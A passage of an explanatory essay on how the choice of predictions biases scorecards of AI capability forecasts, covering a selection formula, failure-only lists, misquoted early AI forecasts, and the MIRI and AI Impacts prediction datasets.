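# Building an unbiased sample of AI capability predictions for scorecards

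## What is a prediction scorecard, and how can the choice of predictions decide its result?

A prediction scorecard is a list of past predictions, each graded on how it turned out. Most compilers summarize the grades as a hit rate, the share of the listed predictions that came true. In artificial intelligence, the entries are often capability claims, statements that an AI system can or cannot do some task, now or by some date. Researchers have been attaching dates to such claims since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed that many people now grade them.

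Some forecasters grade their own predictions. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and the space industry, with dates running to 2050. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, repeats his promise to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years, and he was still doing so in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project grades predictions from its own published scenario of how AI might develop.

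Outsiders also keep scorecards. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 public forecasts by three writers on AI, and the programmer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists' old predictions to see which prediction methods had worked. Magazines and book publishers have long printed collections of experts' blunders.

Most readers use a scorecard to decide whether to believe the same person, camp, or profession next time. An essay at The Wire Science mentions Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 and Henry Markram's 2009 promise to reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade, and it calls ambitious predictions and moving goalposts "the norm" among AI enthusiasts. But a list of examples doesn't show how often something happens, so it can't establish a norm. To generalize from the predictions on a list to those left off it, the reader has to assume that the two groups came true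 about equally often.

### Populations, frames and the chance of getting in

In survey statistics, a scorecard's population is all the predictions it is meant to represent. If the conclusion will be "AI skeptics predict badly", the population is every forecast that AI skeptics made, including dull ones made while answering questions after a talk. The sampling frame is the list of sources the compiler draws from. Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he did not pick them himself, but the list left out any futurist Wikipedia's editors had never heard of.

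Each prediction in the population also has an inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up on the scorecard. For predictions outside the frame, that chance is zero. An editor working from memory never sets these probabilities, but they still exist, and they are higher for predictions that come to mind more easily.

Selection bias arises when a prediction's chance of being included is related to whether it came true. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) defines it more generally, as occurring when the probability of recording a value varies with the values that went unrecorded. Unequal chances of inclusion don't cause this bias by themselves. An editor who listed only predictions made on Tuesdays would leave out most of the population but still get an unbiased hit rate, since those predictions presumably fail about as often as the rest.

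A dispute about a scorecard can be entirely about which population of predictions it should sample. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from hundreds of political experts and found that the average expert barely beat random guessing. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard and controversial questions. Tetlock said the questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, and Caplan took this to mean that they excluded everything on which experts had reached a solid consensus. If he was right, Tetlock's sample may be good for forecasts on contested questions, but it is a poor sample of everything experts believe, because it leaves out the questions on which they would probably do best. Caplan had no figures for the missing questions, though. The economist Robin Hanson replied under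 the post that it was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

### The selection formula

Suppose a population holds $N$ predictions and a share $h$ of them came true. A true prediction gets onto the scorecard with probability $a$ and a false one with probability $b$. On average the scorecard then has $hNa$ true entries and $(1-h)Nb$ false ones. Divide the true entries by the total, and $N$ cancels:

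$$\text{hit rate on the scorecard} = \frac{ha}{ha+(1-h)b}$$

When $a=b$, the right-hand side is $h$, and the scorecard is fair no matter how few predictions it holds. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The real odds that a prediction came true are $h/(1-h)$, and the odds on the scorecard are the real odds multiplied by $a/b$. So the score depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, not on their absolute sizes.

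Suppose that, of 200 claims that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) would not be able to do some task by a given date, 120 held and 80 failed, a hit rate of 60%. An editor writing about how the claims fared is more likely to notice the failures, because each one brings a demonstration, a news story and usually somebody digging up the old quotation, while a claim that holds produces no news. If the editor notices 5% of the claims that held and 50% of those that failed, the scorecard will contain 6 right claims and 40 wrong ones, a hit rate of 13%.

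Nothing on the list is false. Every quotation can be accurate and every grade correct, and a reader who checked all 46 would still come away thinking that these forecasters were wrong about seven times in eight. (With both inclusion probabilities in hand one could weight the entries and recover the 60%, but editors almost never know them.)

Swapping the two probabilities makes the same people look very accurate. An admirer who remembers half of the claims that held and one in twenty of those that failed will list 60 right and 4 wrong, for a score of 94%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

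| Chance that a true prediction gets in, compared with a false one | Real hit rate 30% | Real hit rate 60% | Real hit rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4% | 13% | 47% |
| Half | 18% | 43% | 82% |
| Equal | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Double | 46% | 75% | 95% |
| Ten times | 81% | 94% | 99% |

If people remember correct and incorrect predictions at rates that differ tenfold, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time can score worse than a coin flip, and one who is usually wrong can score 81%. Even a twofold difference, which an editor could easily have without suspecting it, changes the scores in the middle column by 15 points or more.

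A longer list doesn't remove the bias. If the editor applies the same habits to 2,000 claims instead of 200, the scorecard has 60 right and 400 wrong, and the hit rate is still 13%. But the usual 95% interval around the score narrows from about 3% to 23% with 46 entries to about 10% to 16% with 460, so the editor becomes much more confident in a number that is 47 points off. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the general rule for opinion polls. If the sampled share of the population stays fixed, and so does the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer is, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. The paper calls this the Big Data Paradox, a name it takes from earlier work by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, along with the slogan "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In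 an example in *Six Statistical Senses*, 2.3 million survey responses estimate Donald Trump's vote share no better than a simple random sample of about 400 voters who all answer truthfully.

### Choosing badly and grading badly

The formula assumes that every grade is right, which is a strong assumption in practice. A wrong grade is a measurement error, as when a survey samples the right person but records the wrong answer. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) point out that the statistical framework behind the Big Data Paradox does not account for measurement error. They were defending a very large COVID-19 survey against the charge of selection bias.

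Drug trials offer a rare chance to see errors of selection and grading separately, because the whole population is on file. A company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must register its trials in advance, so even those that go badly leave a record. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 trials of antidepressants from the FDA's files into the journals. The FDA considered 53 of them positive, or 50%. Companies and researchers published 52 of those 53, but only 25 of the 52 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable. Selection alone therefore raised the positive share to 68% of the 77 published trials. Grading then raised it to 81%, because the articles on ten of the negative trials dropped unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary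 one, making the trials look positive. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, so somebody following references would have found an even higher share of positive results.

AI scorecards have no such register, but disputable grades are easy to find. The AI Prophecy Index uses AI to help grade forecasts. It lists as confirmed former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The evidence is mostly the total revenue of three cloud businesses, which don't report their AI revenue separately. A stricter grader might have left the forecast open.

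The State of AI Report is close to a pure case of the grading problem. It grades every prediction it published, so within that population $a$ and $b$ both equal one and there is no selection bias. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit (the report gives both figures) and 67% if they count as full hits. The report acknowledges that grading takes judgment and that its writers grade their own predictions. But the verdicts and reasons are public, so a skeptical reader can regrade all of them in an afternoon. Readers can't correct the editor's scorecard of 46 claims in the same way, because it leaves out the 114 claims that held and went unnoticed.

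The report's 48% also reflects its preference for predicting unlikely events, such as the collapse of a specific acquisition. The report notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. The figure therefore measures how often its bold predictions come true, not how often its predictions about AI would be right in general.

### Lists that admit only failures

Some scorecard compilers set $a$ to zero, which excludes every prediction that came true. The formula then gives a hit rate of 0%, whether the real rate is 5% or 95%.

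Technology writer David Pogue's *Use It Better* column in Scientific American is a well-known sort of example. Pogue collected what he called the worst tech predictions of all time, naming who made them and usually giving the date. He included his own prediction that Apple would probably never make a cell phone, and left out the famous line about 640K of memory because there is no evidence that Bill Gates ever said it. He concluded from the collection that forecasters look especially foolish when they say that something won't happen or isn't possible. Nearly all the predictions on his list are of that kind, apart from three overconfident forecasts by Gates.

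A list confined to AI gives the opposite impression. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned web page, lists 44 statements by 30 people. It includes only missed predictions that have a notable author, a falsifiable claim about AI or automation, a deadline that had passed by August 28, 2026, and a cited later assessment. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. So one collection of failures suggests that pessimists are the poor forecasters, and the other suggests that optimists are. Neither can show which group is wrong more often, because neither records how many forecasts each group made. If optimists published 21 dated forecasts about AI for every one from a pessimist, and both groups' forecasts failed equally often, a list of misses would still split 42 to 2.

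Limiting such a list to one entry per person doesn't remove its bias. Keenable also published a version that did this, which cut the 44 statements to 23, but the hit rate was still zero because the list includes only missed deadlines. Elon Musk has the most entries in the longer version, with six misses. He also predicted in June 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by the end of that month. One did, so the forecast doesn't qualify for the list.

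Boys Who Cried AI's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* seems slightly less selective because it includes forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived. Of its 34 entries, 20 are "Closed" and 14 are "Open". But every closed entry is a failed forecast, and the archive has no label for one that came true. Its preface describes a catalogue of forecasts "that the calendar has since refuted", together with those still open. Keenable's collection of failures also uses this one as a source, citing Boys Who Cried AI for the later assessment of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

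The biggest collection of this type was partly a joke. The journalist Victor Navasky founded an "Institute of Expertology" and asked the public to mail in examples of failed expertise, but not of successes, as Nader reported at the time in *Navasky's Satire*. The expanded edition of the resulting book, Penguin Random House's *The Experts Speak* (1998), contains a couple of thousand errors. These can't show readers "just how much the experts don't know", which is what the publisher's blurb promises. Two thousand errors could come from experts who are nearly always wrong or from experts who made a million statements and got 99.8% of them right.

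Lists like these are still useful. One well-documented miss is enough to refute the claim that serious researchers never get AI badly wrong, and a few dozen are a good place to look for how forecasts go wrong. But Keenable says plainly that its list is not a census. Measuring how often forecasts fail requires also finding the predictions that nobody had a reason to remember. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, did this with her own forecasts in 2026. She had noticed that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, seemed to have failed. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten qualitative forecasts she had made in January and found that the apparent failure was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

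## Do famous quotations and famous forecasters represent what people predicted?

Histories of AI tend to illustrate the optimism of its early decades with the same few quotations. Anyone compiling a scorecard will find these first, because earlier lists already contain them. The resulting list is fair only if the quotations are accurate and resemble what other researchers expected at the time. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) looked into both conditions in a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know whether past AI forecasts had been so inflated that people should discount present ones, so he read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real, but that people commonly exaggerate some of its best-known examples.

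### Simon and Minsky in the original

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." The Boys Who Cried AI archive of failed forecasts dates the line to 1965, files it under artificial general intelligence, and marks it wrong because no machine in 1985 could do every kind of human work.

The sentence comes from an essay on whether machines would manage corporations, in a passage about which jobs would go to machines and which to people. Simon argued from comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving less routine problems, and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon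 meant human-level AI. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois judges that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research.

The quoted sentence is still wrong in context. Comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything, and Simon wrote that machines would be *technologically* capable of any work while people kept some of it for *economic* reasons. So in two consecutive sentences he made a claim about capability that failed and a forecast about employment that, if Langlois is right, mostly held. The archive includes only the claim about capability.

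The most extreme of the famous predictions may never have been made. In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, an early mobile robot. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being." Minsky vehemently denied saying it when he saw the article, and in a 1990s interview he still called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, although according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor.

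Muehlhauser couldn't establish what Minsky actually expected in 1970. Minsky reportedly wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest trace of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written, under his own name, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved."

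A careful compiler would therefore replace the Life quotation with the 1967 one and probably still record a miss, so the hit rate wouldn't change. But the estimate of how far off the early researchers were would change a lot, because the deadline would be one generation instead of three to eight years.

Other famous quotations about computers are also unsupported or incomplete. Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* reports that there is no evidence Thomas Watson of IBM forecast a world market for five computers. It also quotes the missing half of a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that computers seemed to have reached their limits but added that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in 5 years."

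Even so, the founders of AI made some bold predictions, and Muehlhauser found plenty that look just as bad in the original as they do on a list. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would admire. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

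### What the researchers nobody quotes expected

These optimists were a handful of people. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and he suggests that researchers with doubts may have had less motivation to write them down. If so, the record was skewed before anyone compiled lists from it. He did find one eminent doubter, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

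The best evidence of what everyone else predicted is a 1972 poll, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer.

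The poll is hard to reconcile with the Life article of two years earlier. Darrach reported that when he checked Minsky's timetable with other researchers, "give us 15 years" was a common reply. In the poll, roughly three in four respondents estimated more than 20 years.

The poll can also be scored. The 27% had missed by 1992. The 32% had missed by 2022, since few people would argue that a computer had general adult intelligence by then. The remaining 42% were right that it would take more than fifty years. A scorecard based on the founders' dated quotations would show a hit rate close to zero, while one based on the poll would show 42%, though a casual reader might think both covered the same population.

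The figures are less precise than they look. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the 63 people who answered the question seem to have had only five options. Apparently none fell between 20 and 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, so a respondent who expected to wait 35 years had to round to one or the other. The split between the first two groups depends partly on which way people rounded, and the median answer of fifty years may be too long. The 42% is somewhat more reliable, since those respondents could have chosen fifty years but chose a later option. How the 67 came to take part is also unknown. In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts says it found little about the method in Michie's paper and couldn't tell whether he ran the poll himself.

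Even so, the gap between the poll and the public record is large. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, compared the poll with a database of published predictions, six of them from before 1980 (Grace counts eleven in the same database). All six expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole database. If early predictions had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been $(1/2)^6$, or under 2%. But among the eleven surveys that AI Impacts had collected, most of them from after 2005, the 1972 poll's median answer put AI third furthest in the future. So the public statements of the period were unusually optimistic, while the poll was, if anything, unusually pessimistic. Both Grace and AI Impacts expect some difference, because people who publish a date for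 AI tend to be more optimistic than people who only answer a question about it.

But the poll was taken after fifteen years of disappointing progress, and Muehlhauser thinks most researchers had begun to realize how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. He knows of no earlier survey, so we can't tell whether the typical researcher agreed with Simon when he gave his talk in 1957.

### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

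People have also misquoted Hubert Dreyfus, AI's most famous early critic. Dreyfus was a philosopher who spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and wrote a hostile report on AI. The usual story is that he said computers would never play good chess, or would never beat a ten-year-old, and then lost to a computer himself. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked this story against his writings.

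Dreyfus did lose to a computer in 1967, when he was beaten by MacHack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. But his remark about a ten-year-old described a past game. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to "a ten-year old novice" in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess", with only two years left before Simon's deadline. Both statements describe what programs could do when he wrote, and Martin and Williams found no passage in which he ruled out good computer chess forever.

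In 1966, The New Yorker contributed to the story by quoting Simon's prediction of a computer champion within ten years and then summing up Dreyfus's position as "computers can't, and won't." It is unclear whether that meant within the ten years, which would have been right, or ever, which would have been wrong. By 1997, a journalist reported that Dreyfus had "bluntly asserted" that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

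Dreyfus's own recollection erred the other way, in his favor. The day after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he said on television that he had held from the beginning that a computer could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams agree that this follows from what he wrote in 1965, since he granted that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules. But his 1965 report also lists chess in a table of "uncomputable games." He thought, correctly, that no machine could search every possible game, and he doubted that programmers could ever write rules for how a strong player picks out the few moves worth considering. Deep Blue won without a full search or an expert's intuition by searching selectively and drawing on a library of 700,000 grandmaster games, which Dreyfus hadn't anticipated.

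Dreyfus's boldest prediction was broader than chess. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and wrote that significant progress on two of them would need "computers of an entirely different sort." Read literally, this has failed, since ordinary digital computers now write and translate fluently. Muehlhauser, reading him more charitably, argues that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, and finds his criticism of those techniques largely correct and impressive in hindsight. A grader has to choose between these readings, and the story about the ten-year-old includes neither.

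Retelling made Minsky sound more optimistic, and Dreyfus more pessimistic, than anything either is known to have written. The retold claims were also easier to refute. Misquotation of this sort lowers the scores of both optimists and skeptics, so comparing the two groups' scores won't reveal it.

### Are famous forecasters less accurate?

Even if every quotation were authentic and complete, a list of famous people's forecasts could still be unrepresentative, because the people reporters call may forecast differently from everyone else. A forecast of "three to eight years" is more useful to a reporter than one of "four to four hundred", and a forecaster who gives narrow, dramatic answers will be wrong more often unless they also know more.

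Testing this requires forecasts from well-known and obscure people on the same kinds of questions. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports such forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling. The experts assigned a probability to each, and Tetlock compared the probabilities with what happened. Because he asked the questions himself, he could count forecasts whether or not a newspaper would have printed them. This removes the selection bias found in a list of quotations, though Caplan's objection to the choice of questions still applies.

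Tetlock also recorded how much media attention each expert got. The experts in greatest demand tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. His explanation was that experts who apply one big idea to everything forecast poorly but appeal to the media because they tell a clear and confident story. Experts who draw on many ideas and keep qualifying their conclusions forecast better but make less appealing guests.

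It is uncertain how far the tendency Tetlock found among political experts applies to AI, because some of the best-known people in AI run laboratories and see results months before the public does. Few political commentators have a similar advantage. *AI prediction case study 1*, part of a review of famous AI predictions, takes a view similar to Tetlock's about outsiders. It says that prominent journalists, executives and scientists from other fields will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however good they are at their own work. However, it cites general research on judgment rather than a comparison of AI forecasters.

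### An essay that became famous for being right

Forecasts can also become famous for being right. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, announced it in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* and said of the earlier one, "He got it all right." Alexander then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

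*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) comes closest to a numerical grade. It splits the sections for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and grades each one.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, which is an adding mistake.) Kokotajlo was fully right 54% of the time, or 67% if a partial success counts as half. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the predictions were as vague as "The hype is building." However, the grader judged that every clear miss had been at least speculative when Kokotajlo made it.

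A year later, Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate." They gave no overall score. The hits included AI companies earning enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs, and a shift in 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering. Kokotajlo agreed that he had basically missed on propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He had also been too cautious in places, expecting hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026 when, by his account, billions already were.

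This is a good record for a detailed story, and Kokotajlo never claimed that every part of it would happen. How strongly it suggests skill depends on how many other people tried. A writer with a 40% chance of being right on each of 35 unrelated predictions has about a 6% chance of getting 19 or more right, so if Kokotajlo's were the only such essay, luck would be a poor explanation. But if twenty writers of that ability each wrote one, the chance that at least one of them would get 19 or more right is 72%. Readers would remember that essay, and nobody would grade the other nineteen. The predictions in a real scenario are also related. If AI moves faster than expected, many of them come true together, which makes very high scores easier to reach by luck.

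Neither the 2025 grading nor Collier's interview includes another comparable essay from 2021, so we can't tell from them how many such essays nobody has graded. The grading offers a comparison only with Isaac Asimov, which its author calls somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo told Collier that fully fleshed-out scenarios are quite rare, which counts against luck, although he also felt he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Somebody could settle much of this by grading, under the same rules, every 2021 post that made dated predictions about AI on the forum where his appeared. That would take far more work than regrading a famous essay, and people keep grading the famous ones. For example, by mid-2026 *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to human-level AI, had at least three evaluations. The latest,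 *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), graded eight of its major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge.

The interview with Collier also shows how quickly a remembered correct prediction can lead to a claim about whole groups. Kokotajlo said that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", and that the people who were too bullish are a clear minority compared with those who dismissed human-level AI as science fiction. He may well be right, but his claim is about how often each group was wrong, and he supported it with only a few names.

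### Scoring famous claims because they matter

A compiler can reply that famous predictions deserve scoring because they are famous. Boys Who Cried AI justifies its archive on the grounds that public forecasts shape research funding, policy and what people expect. A guess that nobody heard has no such influence, and a government deciding whom to consult has good reason to care more about forecasts that governments listen to.

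This is a legitimate choice of population, but it changes what the hit rate measures. Suppose 100 obscure predictions reach a thousand readers each and 60 come true, while one famous prediction reaches 100,000 readers and fails. The hit rate across all 101 predictions is 59%. If each prediction is weighted by its number of readers, the rate is 30%. The 59% measures how well the forecasters did, while the 30% measures how often a reader came across a forecast that came true. It would be a mistake to quote the 30% as evidence that AI researchers predict badly, since one failed prediction has half the total weight.

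A scorecard of influential predictions also needs a measure of influence from before the outcome was known, such as a magazine's circulation or citations in government documents. Present fame is unsuitable because some predictions are famous only for having failed. A compiler can't assume that a bold statement by an eminent person persuaded anyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both pressed John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers. Pierce had opened by admitting he was no expert on them, and he replied that he was "not at all converted."

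Even the disputed Life quotation would qualify if predictions were chosen by influence. Readers in 1970 saw a date for human-level AI attributed to Minsky, and it could have shaped their expectations whether or not he said it. The quotation would belong on a scorecard of what the public heard about AI, but the failed prediction would be counted against Life rather than Minsky.

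## What did the systematic databases of AI predictions find, and which predictions did they miss?

A compiler can avoid relying on famous quotations by searching the literature for every forecast of one kind. In one much-cited search, the Singularity Institute and Muehlhauser, who later criticized the results for Open Philanthropy, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather published predictions about AI. The institute was a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter found 257 predictions made between the 1950s and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's.

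Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed those 95 predictions to see how well experts could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and left out the other 162. Leaving out undated predictions removes the most pessimistic opinions, because someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible gives no year for it. The paper opens by contrasting a 1987 work that called AI impossible, which can't be plotted on a graph of years, with Darrach's Life article, which put AI just around the corner.

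### Turning a sentence into a year

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of partial AI or superintelligent AI, because there were few of either and the two kinds were about equally common.

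Armstrong had to make judgment calls when predictions were vaguely worded. *AI timeline prediction data* gives the example of "within thirty years", which could be either a range or an end date. If someone wrote in 2010 that AI would arrive within forty years, the predicted date would be 2030, the midpoint, if the phrase were treated as a range, but 2050 if it were treated as an end date.

To his credit, Armstrong published the data both with and without his own estimates. He asked readers to recode the version without them, to choose their criteria in advance, and to report the results whether or not they matched his. (He also left in a prediction he had made himself in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as non-expert and said he no longer stood by it.)

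### What the 95 predictions looked like

Experts, such as AI researchers and software developers, made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. Research on expertise has found that people judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala expected the experts to do badly because nobody forecasting the first human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

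Gaps of fifty years between the experts' predicted dates for AI were common. If two experts are fifty years apart, at least one of them must be off by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives. This result doesn't depend much on how Wang and Potter searched, since finding more predictions could not make these experts agree.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose a date. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that date, about 17% would fall in that range, so the data give the law little support. AI Impacts later reached the same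 conclusion after finding a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, older people would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

The other theory is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant and late enough that the prediction won't be proved wrong during their career. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory. They were more troubled that the two groups' predictions were so similar, and that predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They suspected that experts and non-experts were arriving at their dates in much the same way.

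That may be right, but the samples are small. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 26 in the other, so experts and non-experts could still be quite different. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledge that similar waits don't imply similar accuracy. About two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year band, so "always twenty years away" describes them poorly.

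*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still lists this finding among the known biases of expert surveys, under the name "moving horizon", though with a warning that the dataset was limited. In the report's newer forecasts, the expected date has moved earlier, whereas it would slip by a year every year if AI were always twenty years off. The median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, which cut the wait from 38 years to 24. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which cut the wait from about 50 years to about 7, although Metaculus sets a lower bar for what counts.

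### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts took over the collection and cleaned it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists what changed:

- It removed the results of several large surveys that stood in the data as single predictions, on the grounds that a survey median and one person's public statement are different things.
- It removed duplicates, where two sources had reported the same forecast.
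- It removed repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. Otherwise somebody who gave the same date in every interview could fill a good part of the dataset alone.
- It removed data that someone appeared to have collected in a biased way, if there was no means of correcting the bias.
- It removed entries that didn't seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts says it may have removed some entries for similar reasons. It also fixed typographic errors and added predictions it knew of that the original lacked. Because of those additions, it must have deleted more than 30 entries to get from 95 to 65. The deleted entries are still on the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most with an explanation, so a reader who disagrees can restore them.

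AI Impacts also changed how it turned statements into dates. Instead of one year per prediction, it recorded up to two: the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies that AI is still *less* likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a latest unlikely year of 2080 and no likely year, because the speaker might expect AI in 2081 or never.

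This avoids some of the guesswork in Armstrong's method, which could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But if a person says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, this method records 3000 as the earliest likely year, even though the person probably expects AI far sooner. The likely years are therefore upper limits on when people thought AI would become more likely than not.

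Deleting entries left the median date at 2030 under Armstrong's coding and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046, though a handful of very distant predictions strongly affect the mean. With the new coding, the median earliest likely year was 2037, the median latest unlikely year was 2033, and both means rose to 2067. So the median depended more on how someone interpreted the statements than on which ones AI Impacts deleted. The stable median is only mildly reassuring about the sample, since we can't learn from deleting duplicates what a different search would have found.

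AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's comparisons on the cleaned data. It considered their findings mostly qualitative, so a new analysis might differ only because someone else made the judgments. The claims that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, and that experts' predictions resemble amateurs', therefore still rest on the original 95 entries.

It did check whether predicted waits for AI had changed over the decades, and found little sign that they had. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was 0.13. For any given number of years ahead, the share of people expecting AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points between predictions made before 2000 and those made later, which could easily be chance. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a large change would have been surprising.

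### Whose predictions got in

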